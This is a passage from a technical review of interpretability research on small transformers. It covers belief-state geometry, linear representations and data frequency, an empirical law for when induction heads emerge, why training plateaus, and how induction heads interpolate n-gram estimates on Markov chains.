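With a grammar, the researcher chooses which labels to look for. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, instead derived the expected arrangement of the hidden states from the data source. Their sources were hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens. The best it can do is maintain a belief state, a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every token x:

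η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here η is the current belief, and T(x) contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another.

One simple source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Its three hidden states determine whether the next token is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit. An observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the text begins would have these beliefs:

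| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The beliefs after "1, 0" and "0, 1" give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. After "0, 1", the observer knows that a 0 will follow the random bit. A model that stored only its next-token prediction would lose this distinction.

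Shai and colleagues ran their main experiment on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64-dimensional final layer to the belief states recovered the fractal closely, and its error fell during training. The result barely changed when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the regression alone.

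However, Mess3 can't show whether a model represents belief states or only next-token predictions, because distances between the model's hidden states match both. A source built from two random bits and their exclusive-or can separate the two, because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token prediction. On this source, distances between the model's hidden states matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for next-token probabilities. No single layer contained this arrangement, and the regression worked only on all layers joined together, which also gave it more dimensions to fit.

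Optimal prediction doesn't require this linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without it. The linear form is therefore a finding about trained models that doesn't follow from the data alone. Their models were also very small, and their data sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They did not test whether the models use the belief states to make predictions.

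Architecture also shapes the hidden states at intermediate steps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined transformers trained on Mess3 and found that hidden states in the final layer matched the fractal predicted from the source's statistics, while those between the attention step and the MLP formed a different one. The paper attributes the intermediate shape to attention, which adds up contributions from earlier tokens, with more distant tokens contributing less.

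### How often two words occur together

Researchers can't compute belief states for natural text because its source is unknown, but they can count how often terms appear together in it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two terms of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared in the same training sequence. They did this at eight checkpoints for two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They didn't have the exact training sequences for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, so they counted pairs within whole documents of its training corpus and studied only the final model. All three models are much larger than most in this line of work.

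For each kind of fact, they looked for one linear map from the subject's hidden state s in a middle layer to the final hidden state o that produces the answer, o ≈ Ws + b. They computed the map from the model's derivatives at eight examples and then adjusted its scale, rather than fitting it to labels as a probe would. To score the map, they used it to edit the subject's hidden state and counted how often the model then gave another subject's answer. For example, after an edit of "Miles Davis", the model might answer that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They call this success rate causality.

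Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). It was consistently above 0.9 once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo model. This held for both early and late checkpoints, so the number of examples seems to matter more than the stage of training. Three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on size.

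Scores such as causality can also be used to estimate how often an answer word occurred in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to do this on OLMo. When they applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of the words, compared with 42% for a regression that used the model's log-probabilities and accuracy instead.

Still, common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency. Facts about countries may be easier to represent than facts about stars, regardless of how often each appears. Only training on data with altered counts could separate the effect of frequency from that of ease of representation, and Merullo and colleagues suggest manipulating the data so that counts reach particular thresholds.

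A low score doesn't prove that a model can't recall a fact, either. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although causality was only 44% and each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average. The model probably computes these answers in a way that a single linear map doesn't capture. Frequency is only one statistic of the text, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) instead relates the arrangement of hidden states to symmetry in the statistics.

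### Structure that training did not create

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, argue that supervised methods such as probing can recover the researcher's hypothesis instead of the model's own representation, because they are trained and evaluated on the same measure. Interventions can have this problem too. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses labelled examples to find a direction in the hidden states that, when edited, changes the output as intended. Rozner and Shain cite earlier work in which this method had substantial effects even in randomly initialised models, which should have no mechanism for it to find. Interventions, like probes, therefore need to be compared against an untrained model.

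An alternative to trained probes is to fine-tune a model on a single odd example and see which other predictions change. If a model learns to replace "duck" with the made-up word "glam" in "A duck quacks", the change should spread more to other sentences about the bird than to sentences about ducking. The training step needs no labels, and the method does not assume that representations are linear.

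One test measured whether changes spread separately among comparatives such as "taller" and nouns such as "teacher". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, a trained RoBERTa-large model scored 0.89 and an untrained one 0.52. In the untrained model, changes spread mainly between words that shared a token.

They also applied the method to checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, using sentences such as "I know who the man liked", which has a gap after "liked" because its object, "who", comes earlier. Until about step 512, a change spread equally to other sentences with a gap and to closely matched sentences without one. By step 2,000, it spread more to the sentences with gaps. This distinction emerged at around the time Pythia models were moving beyond bigrams in the experiments by Belrose and colleagues. The timing suggests a link, but neither experiment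 tests whether one change caused the other.

Perturbation measures how new learning spreads, which may differ from how the model makes its ordinary predictions. It doesn't show where in the network the information is, and it is sensitive to how words split into tokens. On the word-ending test, the cosine similarity between hidden states in the best layer separated the two groups better than perturbation did in all five trained models, by 0.001 to 0.17, although choosing that layer required knowing the answers.

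The objection is weaker against some of the earlier results. Shai and colleagues' tests with shuffled labels and early checkpoints show that their regression does not always find the fractal. Merullo and colleagues derived their maps from the model's computation instead of searching for an edit that worked, and the same procedure gave low scores for many rare facts. For the grammar probe, the relevant evidence is how much higher it scored on the trained model than on the untrained one. The difference was nearly 50 points at levels 4 and 5 but only 17 at level 2.

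### When a single component is misleading

A property may not reveal the model's algorithm even if training created it and the model uses it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examines this problem on Dyck languages. The usual way to check nested brackets is with a stack, which stores each opening bracket and removes the most recent one when it closes. A natural approach is therefore to look for an attention head that always attends to the bracket on top of the stack.

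The paper proves that two-layer transformers with a very simple first layer can predict optimally at every length if and only if their attention satisfies a certain balance condition. Some attention patterns that satisfy it look nothing like a stack, and the attention of trained models often did not match the stack pattern. A researcher who looked only at one attention pattern could therefore miss a working solution. The paper calls methods that examine components one at a time "myopic". Its theorem concerns an idealised model, but the problem also applies to a probe on a single layer. For the exclusive-or source, the belief states were readable only from all layers together.

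A well-controlled probe can provide evidence that training has made a property linearly readable at a particular place in the model by a particular step. For level 2 of the grammar, the evidence justifies this claim at step 25,000 but not at step 2,500. An intervention can also show that the output depends on the property. Identifying the algorithm requires following the information through several components.

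## Predicting when induction heads form from repetition in the data

Researchers can roughly predict, before training starts, when a small language model will form induction heads. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that the heads appear abruptly and early in training. In their models with more than one layer, the heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Meanwhile, the difference between the models' loss at the 50th token of a text and their lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. The loss curve also had a small bump during this period. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

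The predictions that changed most were in repeated text, and some of them got worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". So copying helps only when repeated tokens tend to continue the same way.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, which is part of what a previous-token head does. With this change, one-layer models also improved suddenly, and deeper models did so earlier. This is evidence that the jump depends on the induction mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the jump comes after 2.5 billion tokens rather than 50 million. No scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with the jump.

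### Measuring the emergence point

To find out what determines when induction heads form, Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). They trained a two-layer model with eight heads per layer on English web text from the CC100 corpus. They tried batches of 4 to 512 sequences with a context of 1,024 tokens, and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch of 16 sequences.

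At each checkpoint they showed the model 50 random tokens twice, or fewer for models with short contexts, and recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They then fitted three connected straight lines to the scores across checkpoints, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. The emergence point is where the first line meets the second.

Very short contexts need a correction, because a head with only four tokens to choose from will give each of them a lot of attention by chance. A simulation of random attention gave chance thresholds of 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 for contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens. None of the models with these context lengths exceeded its threshold, so the team concluded that they had formed no induction heads. More than 95% of texts this short contain no repeated bigram.

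### The emergence law

The regression used 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, including six Pythia models. Model size had no detectable effect on the emergence point. The number of updates before induction heads emerge was approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

and the number of tokens was

N = U × B × C = e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the two powers are about 2.79 and 73.5, with a product of 205. Dividing e^13.26, or about 574,000, by this product gives a prediction of about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, for a total of 46 million. With a batch of 512, the prediction falls to about 780 updates, but each covers 524,288 tokens, so the total rises to 407 million.

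A batch 32 times larger therefore needs 3.6 times fewer updates but 8.9 times as many tokens. Each update moves the weights a limited distance in the direction of the average gradient. Averaging over more text makes that direction more accurate, but the weights still have to travel most of the same distance, so the number of updates falls by a smaller factor than the batch size grows.

For six configurations, the team trained models from three random seeds. The table compares their average emergence points, converted from logarithms, with the law:

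| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The law gets the scale right but overestimates the savings from larger batches and longer contexts. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 saved only 16% of the updates, while the law predicts 40%. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 saved 11% instead of 35%. The benefit of more tokens per update evidently runs out, which a power law can't represent.

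Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens. This overstates how well the law predicts, because both quantities contain the factor B × C, which varies by more than a thousandfold across the models. A harder test is to predict the updates for models left out of the regression. In that test, the law explained 77% to 93% of the variance, depending on which models the team left out.

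The exponents are less certain than two decimal places suggest. Fitting the six configurations in the table gives a batch exponent of 0.47 instead of 0.37. The choice of measure changes the exponents even more. When the team defined emergence by how accurately the model completes the repeated sequence, the exponents rose to 0.59 and 0.80, and the prediction for a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024 became about 9,200 updates. A head apparently starts to attend to the right token well before the model reliably ranks the right answer first.

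The learning-rate schedule may also account for part of the law. Each of the team's own runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1% of training, or 10 million tokens. With a batch of 16 and a context of 64, this warmup took up about 9,800 of the 20,300 updates before the induction heads emerged. With a batch of 512 and a context of 1,024, it took up 19 of 810 updates. The low initial learning rate could therefore have caused some of the delay in runs with fewer tokens per update.

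The law is inaccurate for the two-layer model whose learning stages Hoogland and colleagues dated. For that model's batch size of 100 and context length of 1,024, the law predicts that induction heads form after about 1,400 updates, but they only began to form at around step 8,500. The model differed from those used to fit the law in several ways, including having no MLP layers and using a different tokeniser. The law's constant probably depends on such choices, so it would need refitting for a new architecture.

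### How often and how reliably bigrams repeat

A longer context puts more tokens in each update but also contains more repeated bigrams. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed, cut natural text into chunks of 64 tokens, and chose chunks so that a set share of them contained a repeated bigram. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and reach a higher value. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the chunks contained repeats.

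Repetition did not significantly change the emergence point (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). From this, the team concludes that the number of tokens per update determines when the heads form, while repetition determines whether they form and how strong they are. The claim about repetition has good support, but the claim about timing is less certain because the correlation points towards earlier emergence with more repetition, and a few models are not enough to rule out such an effect. Context also has a larger exponent than batch size in the law, although doubling either adds the same number of tokens to an update, which suggests that context has an additional effect.

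For finer control, the team defined two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already occurred in it. *Reliability* is the number of repeated bigrams divided by the number of repeated tokens. Take this ten-token example:

*the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat*

Four of the ten tokens are repeats (two of the three uses of "the", the second "cat" and the second "sat"), so the frequency is 4/10. Two bigrams recur, "the cat" and "cat sat", so the reliability is 2/4. The second "the" lowers the reliability because "mat" follows it instead of "cat".

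The team generated training text from the bigram statistics of CC100 and set the two quantities to chosen values. The first half of each 64-token sequence contained no repeated tokens, and the second half repeated tokens from the first at the required rates. The team trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities.

There was a clear boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that did not. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed when reliability was 0.3 or more. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even when 90% of the tokens in the second half were repeats. The fitted boundary is

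reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

which requires a reliability of about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.89 at 0.01. The curve marks a predicted score of 0.5, so weaker heads can form a little below it.

The number of repeated bigrams alone therefore doesn't determine whether induction heads form. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination led to induction heads. In the fitted model, the score was about 2.7 times as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. This makes sense if training penalises copying when repeats are unreliable, as in the "Mrs Potter" example. At a reliability of 0.1, a head that always copied would be wrong nine times in ten.

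The boundary doesn't apply directly to natural text. In 64-token pieces of CC100, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is only 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, but models trained on this text still formed induction heads. This is probably because natural repetition is uneven. A surname may have the same continuation almost every time while "the" rarely does, so copying can be worthwhile for some tokens even when the average is low. The generated text used the same rate for every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is a sensible way to simulate language.

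### Categories and word frequencies near the boundary

The last experiment replaced the CC100 statistics with artificial ones. The team built nine sources that differed in three properties:

- **Local dependency**, meaning that the current token affects which token comes next.
- **Categories**, or groups of tokens with similar continuations, as nouns have in English.
- **The marginal distribution**, meaning the overall frequencies of the tokens, which were Zipfian, Gaussian or uniform.

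There are nine sources instead of twelve because a source without local dependency can't have categories. If the current token has no effect, all tokens have the same continuations.

When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, none of the nine sources produced induction heads. When both were 0.9, all six sources with local dependency did. Categories and marginal distribution mattered only near the boundary between settings where heads formed and settings where they didn't. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only for the Zipfian source with both local dependency and categories, the source most like natural language.

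Models trained on the three sources without local dependency never formed induction heads according to the prefix-matching score, but other measures gave different results. With frequency and reliability at 0.9, some heads in these models scored low on prefix matching but still raised the probability of the correct token, and the models completed repeated sequences. The imposed repetition also means that the tokens in the generated text were not really independent of each other. It is therefore too strong to say that local dependency is necessary, and these models may copy in another way. Aoyama and colleagues say the reason for the difference between the measures remains unclear.

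### Why the change is abrupt

The law predicts when the change happens but doesn't explain why it is sudden. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) traced the suddenness to parts of the circuit that depend on each other. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to look them up in the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for a while before jumping to nearly 100%.

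To find the cause of the delay, they used a method they call clamping, which fixes some of the model's internal computations at the correct values from the first step of training, so the model has to learn only the rest. They isolated three parts this way: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys in the induction head, and the copying of the attended label to the output. When two of these were clamped, the model learned the third smoothly, with little or no plateau.

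A product of three numbers shows why. If the output is a × b × c, the gradient for a is proportional to b × c. When all three numbers start near zero, their gradients are small and they change slowly. As one grows, the others learn faster, and the loss eventually drops steeply. If b and c instead start at their final values, a approaches its final value at a steadily slowing rate.

Singh and colleagues also found that more image classes slowed only the matching, while more labels slowed only the copying. They suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. A large vocabulary also splits words into fewer tokens, which reduces repetition. In 1,024-token pieces of CC100, reliability is 0.17 with T5's 32,000-token vocabulary and 0.12 with Llama 3's 128,000-token vocabulary. An experiment on vocabulary size would have to separate the effect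 of harder copying from the effect of less repetition.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived the length of such a plateau for a simpler task. The input is T random vectors of dimension d, and the answer depends only on the last one. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant vector has a weight of just 1/T, and the model learns slowly what to do with it. Until it has learned some of that, it gains nothing by attending to the right place. The time needed to leave the plateau is approximately

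(√d · T / 2) ln(ε √d · T)

where ε sets how far the loss must fall. If the relevant vector appears several times in the input, its initial weight is that many times larger, and the plateau is shorter by about the same factor.

They then trained transformers on associative recall, in which the context lists pairs of tokens and the model must give the partner of a final query token. The length of the plateau grew as the number of pairs to the power of 2.25. Repeating the query within the context, known as burstiness in work on few-shot learning, made learning up to four times faster. Using a few tokens as the query more often across the training set made it about twice as fast. With too much repetition, however, the models did worse on test sequences without repeats. When the query occurs several times, a model can use the shortcut of answering with its most frequent partner.

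Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved a similar result for a simplified two-layer transformer. The time until an induction head emerges grows as N², where N is the number of item–label pairs in the context. They reduced the model to three adjustable numbers, which correspond to the three parts that clamping isolated. They showed that these always emerge in the same order: copying to the output, then matching in the second layer, then attention to the previous token in the first.

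The quadratic growth arises because both layers average over the context before training. Averaging in the second layer means the correct label contributes about 1/N of that layer's output. Averaging in the first layer means the item that should identify that label reaches the second layer at a strength of about 1/N. The signal for learning to match is therefore about 1/N².

In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, however, previous-token heads formed before induction heads. In ordinary text, a previous-token head helps to predict trigrams and other short patterns, so it is useful before any induction head exists. In the simplified task, it is useful only as part of the induction circuit.

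### Whether longer contexts help or hurt

A longer context made induction heads form after fewer updates in language models, but delayed them in the recall tasks. These results seem contradictory at first.

Counting tokens instead of updates seems to remove the conflict. By the emergence law, doubling the context of a language model raises the number of tokens needed by 30%. In the associative recall task, at a fixed batch size, doubling the number of pairs multiplies the updates by 4.8 and the tokens by about 9.5. Both kinds of model then need more text when contexts are longer. (Muşat and colleagues assume a gradient computed over all possible inputs, so their result has no batch size or token count to compare.)

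But this agreement arises mostly because each update contains more tokens. A fairer comparison keeps the number of tokens per update constant by halving the batch whenever the context doubles. The law then predicts 16% fewer updates and 16% fewer tokens for the longer context. With the exponents from the three-seed runs, the saving is only 8%, so its size is uncertain. Still, the law does not predict the steep delay seen in the recall tasks, whether training is measured in updates or tokens.

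The remaining difference comes from the tasks. In the recall tasks, the loss counts one prediction per sequence, and every extra pair is a distractor that dilutes the signal. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so a longer context gives it more to learn from, including more repeated bigrams. Aoyama and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and they expect the distractors to dominate once longer contexts stop bringing other benefits. With a batch of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, they saw signs of induction heads forming later at the longest contexts, but they caution that this may not be systematic and that its cause is unknown.

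## Testing what a small model computes on Markov chains

For natural text, nobody knows the true probability of the next token, so researchers can't tell how close an induction head comes to making the best possible use of its context. In a Markov chain of order 1, a table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each next token after each current one. Researchers who generate the training text from such tables can calculate the best possible prediction and compare the model's prediction with it.

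### A new chain for every sequence

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues drew a new random table of transition probabilities for each training sequence. The model never sees the same chain again, so storing its table in the weights is useless, and the model has to estimate the probabilities from the tokens in its context. If the chains came from a fixed, finite set, the model could memorise them.

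Most of their chains had an alphabet of two or three tokens, and the sequences were 100 tokens long. Each row of the table came from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible set of probabilities equally likely. Suppose that the current token i has N earlier occurrences, and that token j came next in c of them. The best estimate is then

p(j after i) = (c + 1) / (N + V)

where V is the size of the alphabet. This is bigram counting in which every possible continuation starts with a count of one. It is the Bayes-optimal prediction, meaning that no other method has a lower average loss on chains drawn in this way. The formula is exact if the first token is uniformly random. Edelman and colleagues drew the first token from the chain's long-run frequencies, which makes a small difference that disappears as the context grows.

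Take this sequence from a three-token alphabet:

*A B C A B A C B A B*

The current token is B. It has three earlier occurrences, followed by C, A and A. Three simple strategies give these predictions:

| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: ignore the context | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unigram: count the tokens in the context | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Bigram: count what followed B, adding one to each count | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

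### From uniform to unigram to bigram

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions and those of each strategy. The models started with uniform predictions. Their loss then fell quickly to that of the unigram strategy, stayed almost flat for a long time, and fell quickly again to near the Bayes-optimal loss. During the plateau, the predictions were closest to those of the unigram strategy, and after the second drop they were closest to those of the bigram strategy. Ten runs with different random seeds all had this pattern, although the timing of the drops varied.

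The attention patterns changed along with the predictions. At first, each head spread its attention evenly. By the end of training, the two layers had formed the induction circuit. Edelman and colleagues call the second-layer head a statistical induction head because it averages over all the matches instead of copying one. One-layer models, with or without MLP layers, never got noticeably past the unigram level, even with eight times as much training.

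The team also trained models on chains in which the next token depends on the last two. Models with three heads per layer went through four stages in training, which matched the uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram strategies. Models with one head per layer never did better than the bigram strategy. *What One Cannot, Two Can* later proved that one head in each of two layers can be enough for such chains, so the single-head models' result could be due to a failure of training or a limit of the attention-only design.

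To test whether the unigram stage helps or hinders learning the bigram solution, Edelman and colleagues changed the mix of two-token chains used in training. If A is as likely to follow A as B is to follow B, both tokens are equally common in the long run, so counting them doesn't help predict the next one. Models trained mostly on chains close to this kind learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original mix. The team concludes that the unigram solution probably delays the bigram one.

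However, the change also made the bigram pattern stronger. Let λ be the probability of A after A minus the probability of A after B, so λ = 0 means the current token has no effect on the next. The average of λ² is 1/6 in the original mix and 1/3 in chains where the two tokens are equally common. Some of the speed-up may therefore come from clearer evidence about transitions. Training on balanced chains with the original spread of λ would separate the two explanations.

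A simplified model gives a reason for the detour. Its first layer has one weight for each distance it can look back, and its second layer is a table for matching tokens. The first gradient step pushes the second layer towards matching each token with itself, but the first layer mostly learns to favour the current position. The weight for the previous position becomes the largest only after the second step. If the first layer favours the current position and the second layer has barely moved from its uniform start, the model only counts tokens, which is the unigram strategy.

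The same analysis predicted that the first layer should temporarily favour looking back any odd number of tokens, a side effect that does not help with the task. For balanced two-token chains, the gradient for looking back d tokens depends on the average of λ^(d+1). Since λ is negative as often as it is positive, this average is zero when d is even and positive when d is odd. Edelman and colleagues saw this alternating pattern in their transformers shortly before the second drop in loss, which suggests that the simplified model captures part of how the transformers learn.

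### Why training pauses

This analysis covers only two gradient steps on two-token chains. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains the plateaus for alphabets of any size and dependencies of any length. It shows that weights that compute a shorter n-gram estimate than the task requires are near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero.

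Consider a chain in which the next token depends on the last two. After "A B", the next token is A with probability 0.9, and after "B B" with probability 0.3. If the two contexts are equally common, a perfect bigram estimator gives A a probability of 0.6 after B. The argument then has four steps:

1. For any weight θ, the gradient of the loss is the average, over all texts, of the model's error multiplied by the weight's effect on the log-probabilities:

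   ∂L/∂θ = E[ Σ (p_model − p_true) · ∂ ln p_model/∂θ ]

   The sum is over possible next tokens.

2. Suppose that, for a given chain, a small change in any weight has an effect that depends only on the current token. All errors on texts ending in B then have the same multipliers, so only their average matters.

3. For a perfect bigram estimator, that average is zero. In the example, the model's probability for A is 0.3 too low after "A B" and 0.3 too high after "B B". Raising it in both contexts would help in one as much as it would hurt in the other, so the gradient is zero even though both predictions are wrong.

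4. A two-layer transformer has weights that satisfy the condition in step 2. One first-layer head fetches the previous token. Another head, which could fetch the token before that, outputs zero, and the second layer gives no weight to its output. Changing only the head or only the second layer has no effect, so neither has a gradient. Positions that receive almost no attention also contribute almost nothing to the gradient, because of how softmax works.

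The same argument applies to every k-gram estimator shorter than the chain's true dependency. To leave the plateau, the model must start using the older token in two places at once. Singh and colleagues explained the abrupt formation of induction heads in a similar way, using a product of small numbers.

The gradient is exactly zero only in the limit of an infinitely long sequence, where the counts in the context equal the true k-gram probabilities, and infinitely large attention weights, where all attention goes to matching positions. For a sequence of length T and weights of scale c, the bound on the gradient has two terms, one proportional to √c times the squared error of the k-gram counts and the other to T√c·e^(−c). The second term shrinks very quickly as c grows. Varre and colleagues state that the first decays exponentially with T, but the squared error of an estimated frequency normally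 falls only as 1/T. The gradient would still vanish in their limit, but more slowly than they suggest.

The theorem also doesn't prove that training reaches these points or predict how long it stays there. Varre and colleagues suggest that the curvature of the loss or the noise in training eventually moves the model away from them.

Their experiments test whether training reaches these points. They trained a simplified two-layer transformer on sequences of 32 tokens from a five-token alphabet, with each token depending on the previous two. Early in training, both first-layer heads spread their attention evenly. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, so the model behaved like a bigram estimator. One head's attention then shifted to the token two positions back, and the model became a trigram estimator. In a run where each token depended on the previous three, the loss levelled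 off near the values for 1-, 2- and 3-gram estimators before reaching the 4-gram value. In longer sequences, the gradient stayed small on the plateaus and spiked between them, as the theory predicts.

The architecture also helps to determine the stages. In these chains, the older of the two context tokens is as informative as the more recent one, and under some extra assumptions, an estimator that uses only the older token is also near-stationary. Yet in all five seeds that Varre and colleagues examined, the heads attended to the most recent token first. This order can't come from the data. They suspect that matching the most recent token is easier because the second layer has that token without help from the first.

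Models with MLP layers had only one intermediate plateau, at the unigram level. A single head learned to attend to both context tokens at about the same time, so the model skipped the bigram stage. Training therefore does not always pause at a near-stationary point.

### What the finished circuit estimates

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) describes an induction head on a Markov chain as a plain bigram counter, whose estimates approach the true probabilities as the sequence grows. Plain counting works badly on short sequences. If the vocabulary has five tokens and each token depends on the previous two, there are 25 possible contexts, but a sequence of 32 tokens contains only 30 transitions, so many contexts occur once or never. It also gives zero probability to any continuation that has not yet occurred.

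D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that the circuit can do better than this. It compares the current context with the context before each earlier position, and the attention to that position depends on how many tokens match. The predicted probability of token m is

p(m) = (b/V + Σ w_s·[x_s = m]) / (b + Σ w_s)

The sums run over earlier positions s that have a full context, and [x_s = m] is 1 if the token at s is m and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, w_s = e^(β × number of matching tokens), where β sets the strength of matching. In general, each place in the context can have its own β. The number b is the weight on a special beginning-of-sequence token, which is zero if the text has no such token.

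Suppose the next token in the sequence *A B C A B A C B A B* depends on the last two tokens, so the current context is "A B". Each matching token multiplies the weight by w = e^β.

| Match with "A B" | Tokens that followed | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both tokens | C, A | w² |
| One token | B, A | w |
| Neither token | A, B, C, B | 1 |

The score for A is therefore w² + w + 1, out of a total of 2w² + 2w + 4. The predictions are:

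| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak matching, w = 2 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Strong matching, w = 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Exact matches only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exact matches and a beginning-of-sequence token | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A partial match works like a shorter n-gram. A position that matches in both tokens has a weight of w², which equals 1 + 2(w − 1) + (w − 1)². The 1 is the weight every position gets regardless of context, each of the two (w − 1) terms comes from a match on a single token, and (w − 1)² comes from the exact match. Adding up each part over all positions gives the contribution of each context length. With w = 2, half of the prediction comes from overall token frequencies, 38% from single-token matches and 13% from exact matches. With w = 10, the shares are 4%, 24% and 72%.

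Mixing n-gram estimates of different lengths is an old smoothing method called Jelinek–Mercer interpolation. The classical version uses fixed mixing weights and only unbroken n-grams. In the transformer, the mixing weights depend on how many matches the sequence contains, and matches can have gaps. If there are no exact matches, the prediction automatically relies on partial ones, which resembles backoff.

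The last row of the table shows the other smoothing mechanism. The beginning-of-sequence token is the same in every text, so attention to it adds a fixed amount to each candidate. In this row, its weight equals that of three exact matches, which gives each of the three candidates one extra count. The estimates are (1 + 1)/(2 + 3) for A and C and (0 + 1)/(2 + 3) for B. This is the add-one rule from the Bayes-optimal formula, applied to contexts of two tokens.

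### Trained models under two kinds of chain

To test whether transformers learn these mechanisms in training, D'Angelo and colleagues used sequences with a five-token alphabet in which each token depended on the previous two. They compared a simplified transformer with weights set according to the theory, a trained version of it, and a standard two-layer transformer with MLP layers. They computed the loss only on the prediction after the final token.

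The chains come from two priors. With the independent prior, each two-token context has its own unrelated probabilities, and the best predictor adds one to each count. With the hierarchical prior, contexts that end in the same token tend to have similar continuations, so a model can learn something about "A B" from what followed "C B".

| Prior | Beginning-of-sequence token | Trained models | Comparison with count-based methods |
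|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Absent | Attend to exact and partial matches | Close to Bayes-optimal, and better than plain counting on short sequences |
| Independent | Present | Attend to exact matches and the special token | Close to Bayes-optimal at all positions |
| Hierarchical | Present | Attend to exact and partial matches | Better than adding any of the tested constants to the counts |

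Under the independent prior, partial matches contain no information about the current context's probabilities. They help only by spreading some probability over continuations that have not yet occurred, so the model stops using them when the special token can do this instead. The best match weight, w, also increases with sequence length, because exact counts become more reliable. An approximate formula by D'Angelo and colleagues gives a w of about 5 for 32 tokens and 85 for 1,024.

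Under the hierarchical prior, the models kept using partial matches even with the special token available. They gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than on the older token. This makes sense because, under this prior, contexts that share their most recent token tend to have more similar probabilities than contexts that share only the older one. The theoretical construction, with two trainable match weights, did about as well as the fully trained models.

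The finished circuit has the same layout under both priors, but the statistics of the chains determine how it uses partial matches. The preference for the most recent token also comes from the data here, unlike the order in which heads formed in the experiments by Varre and colleagues.
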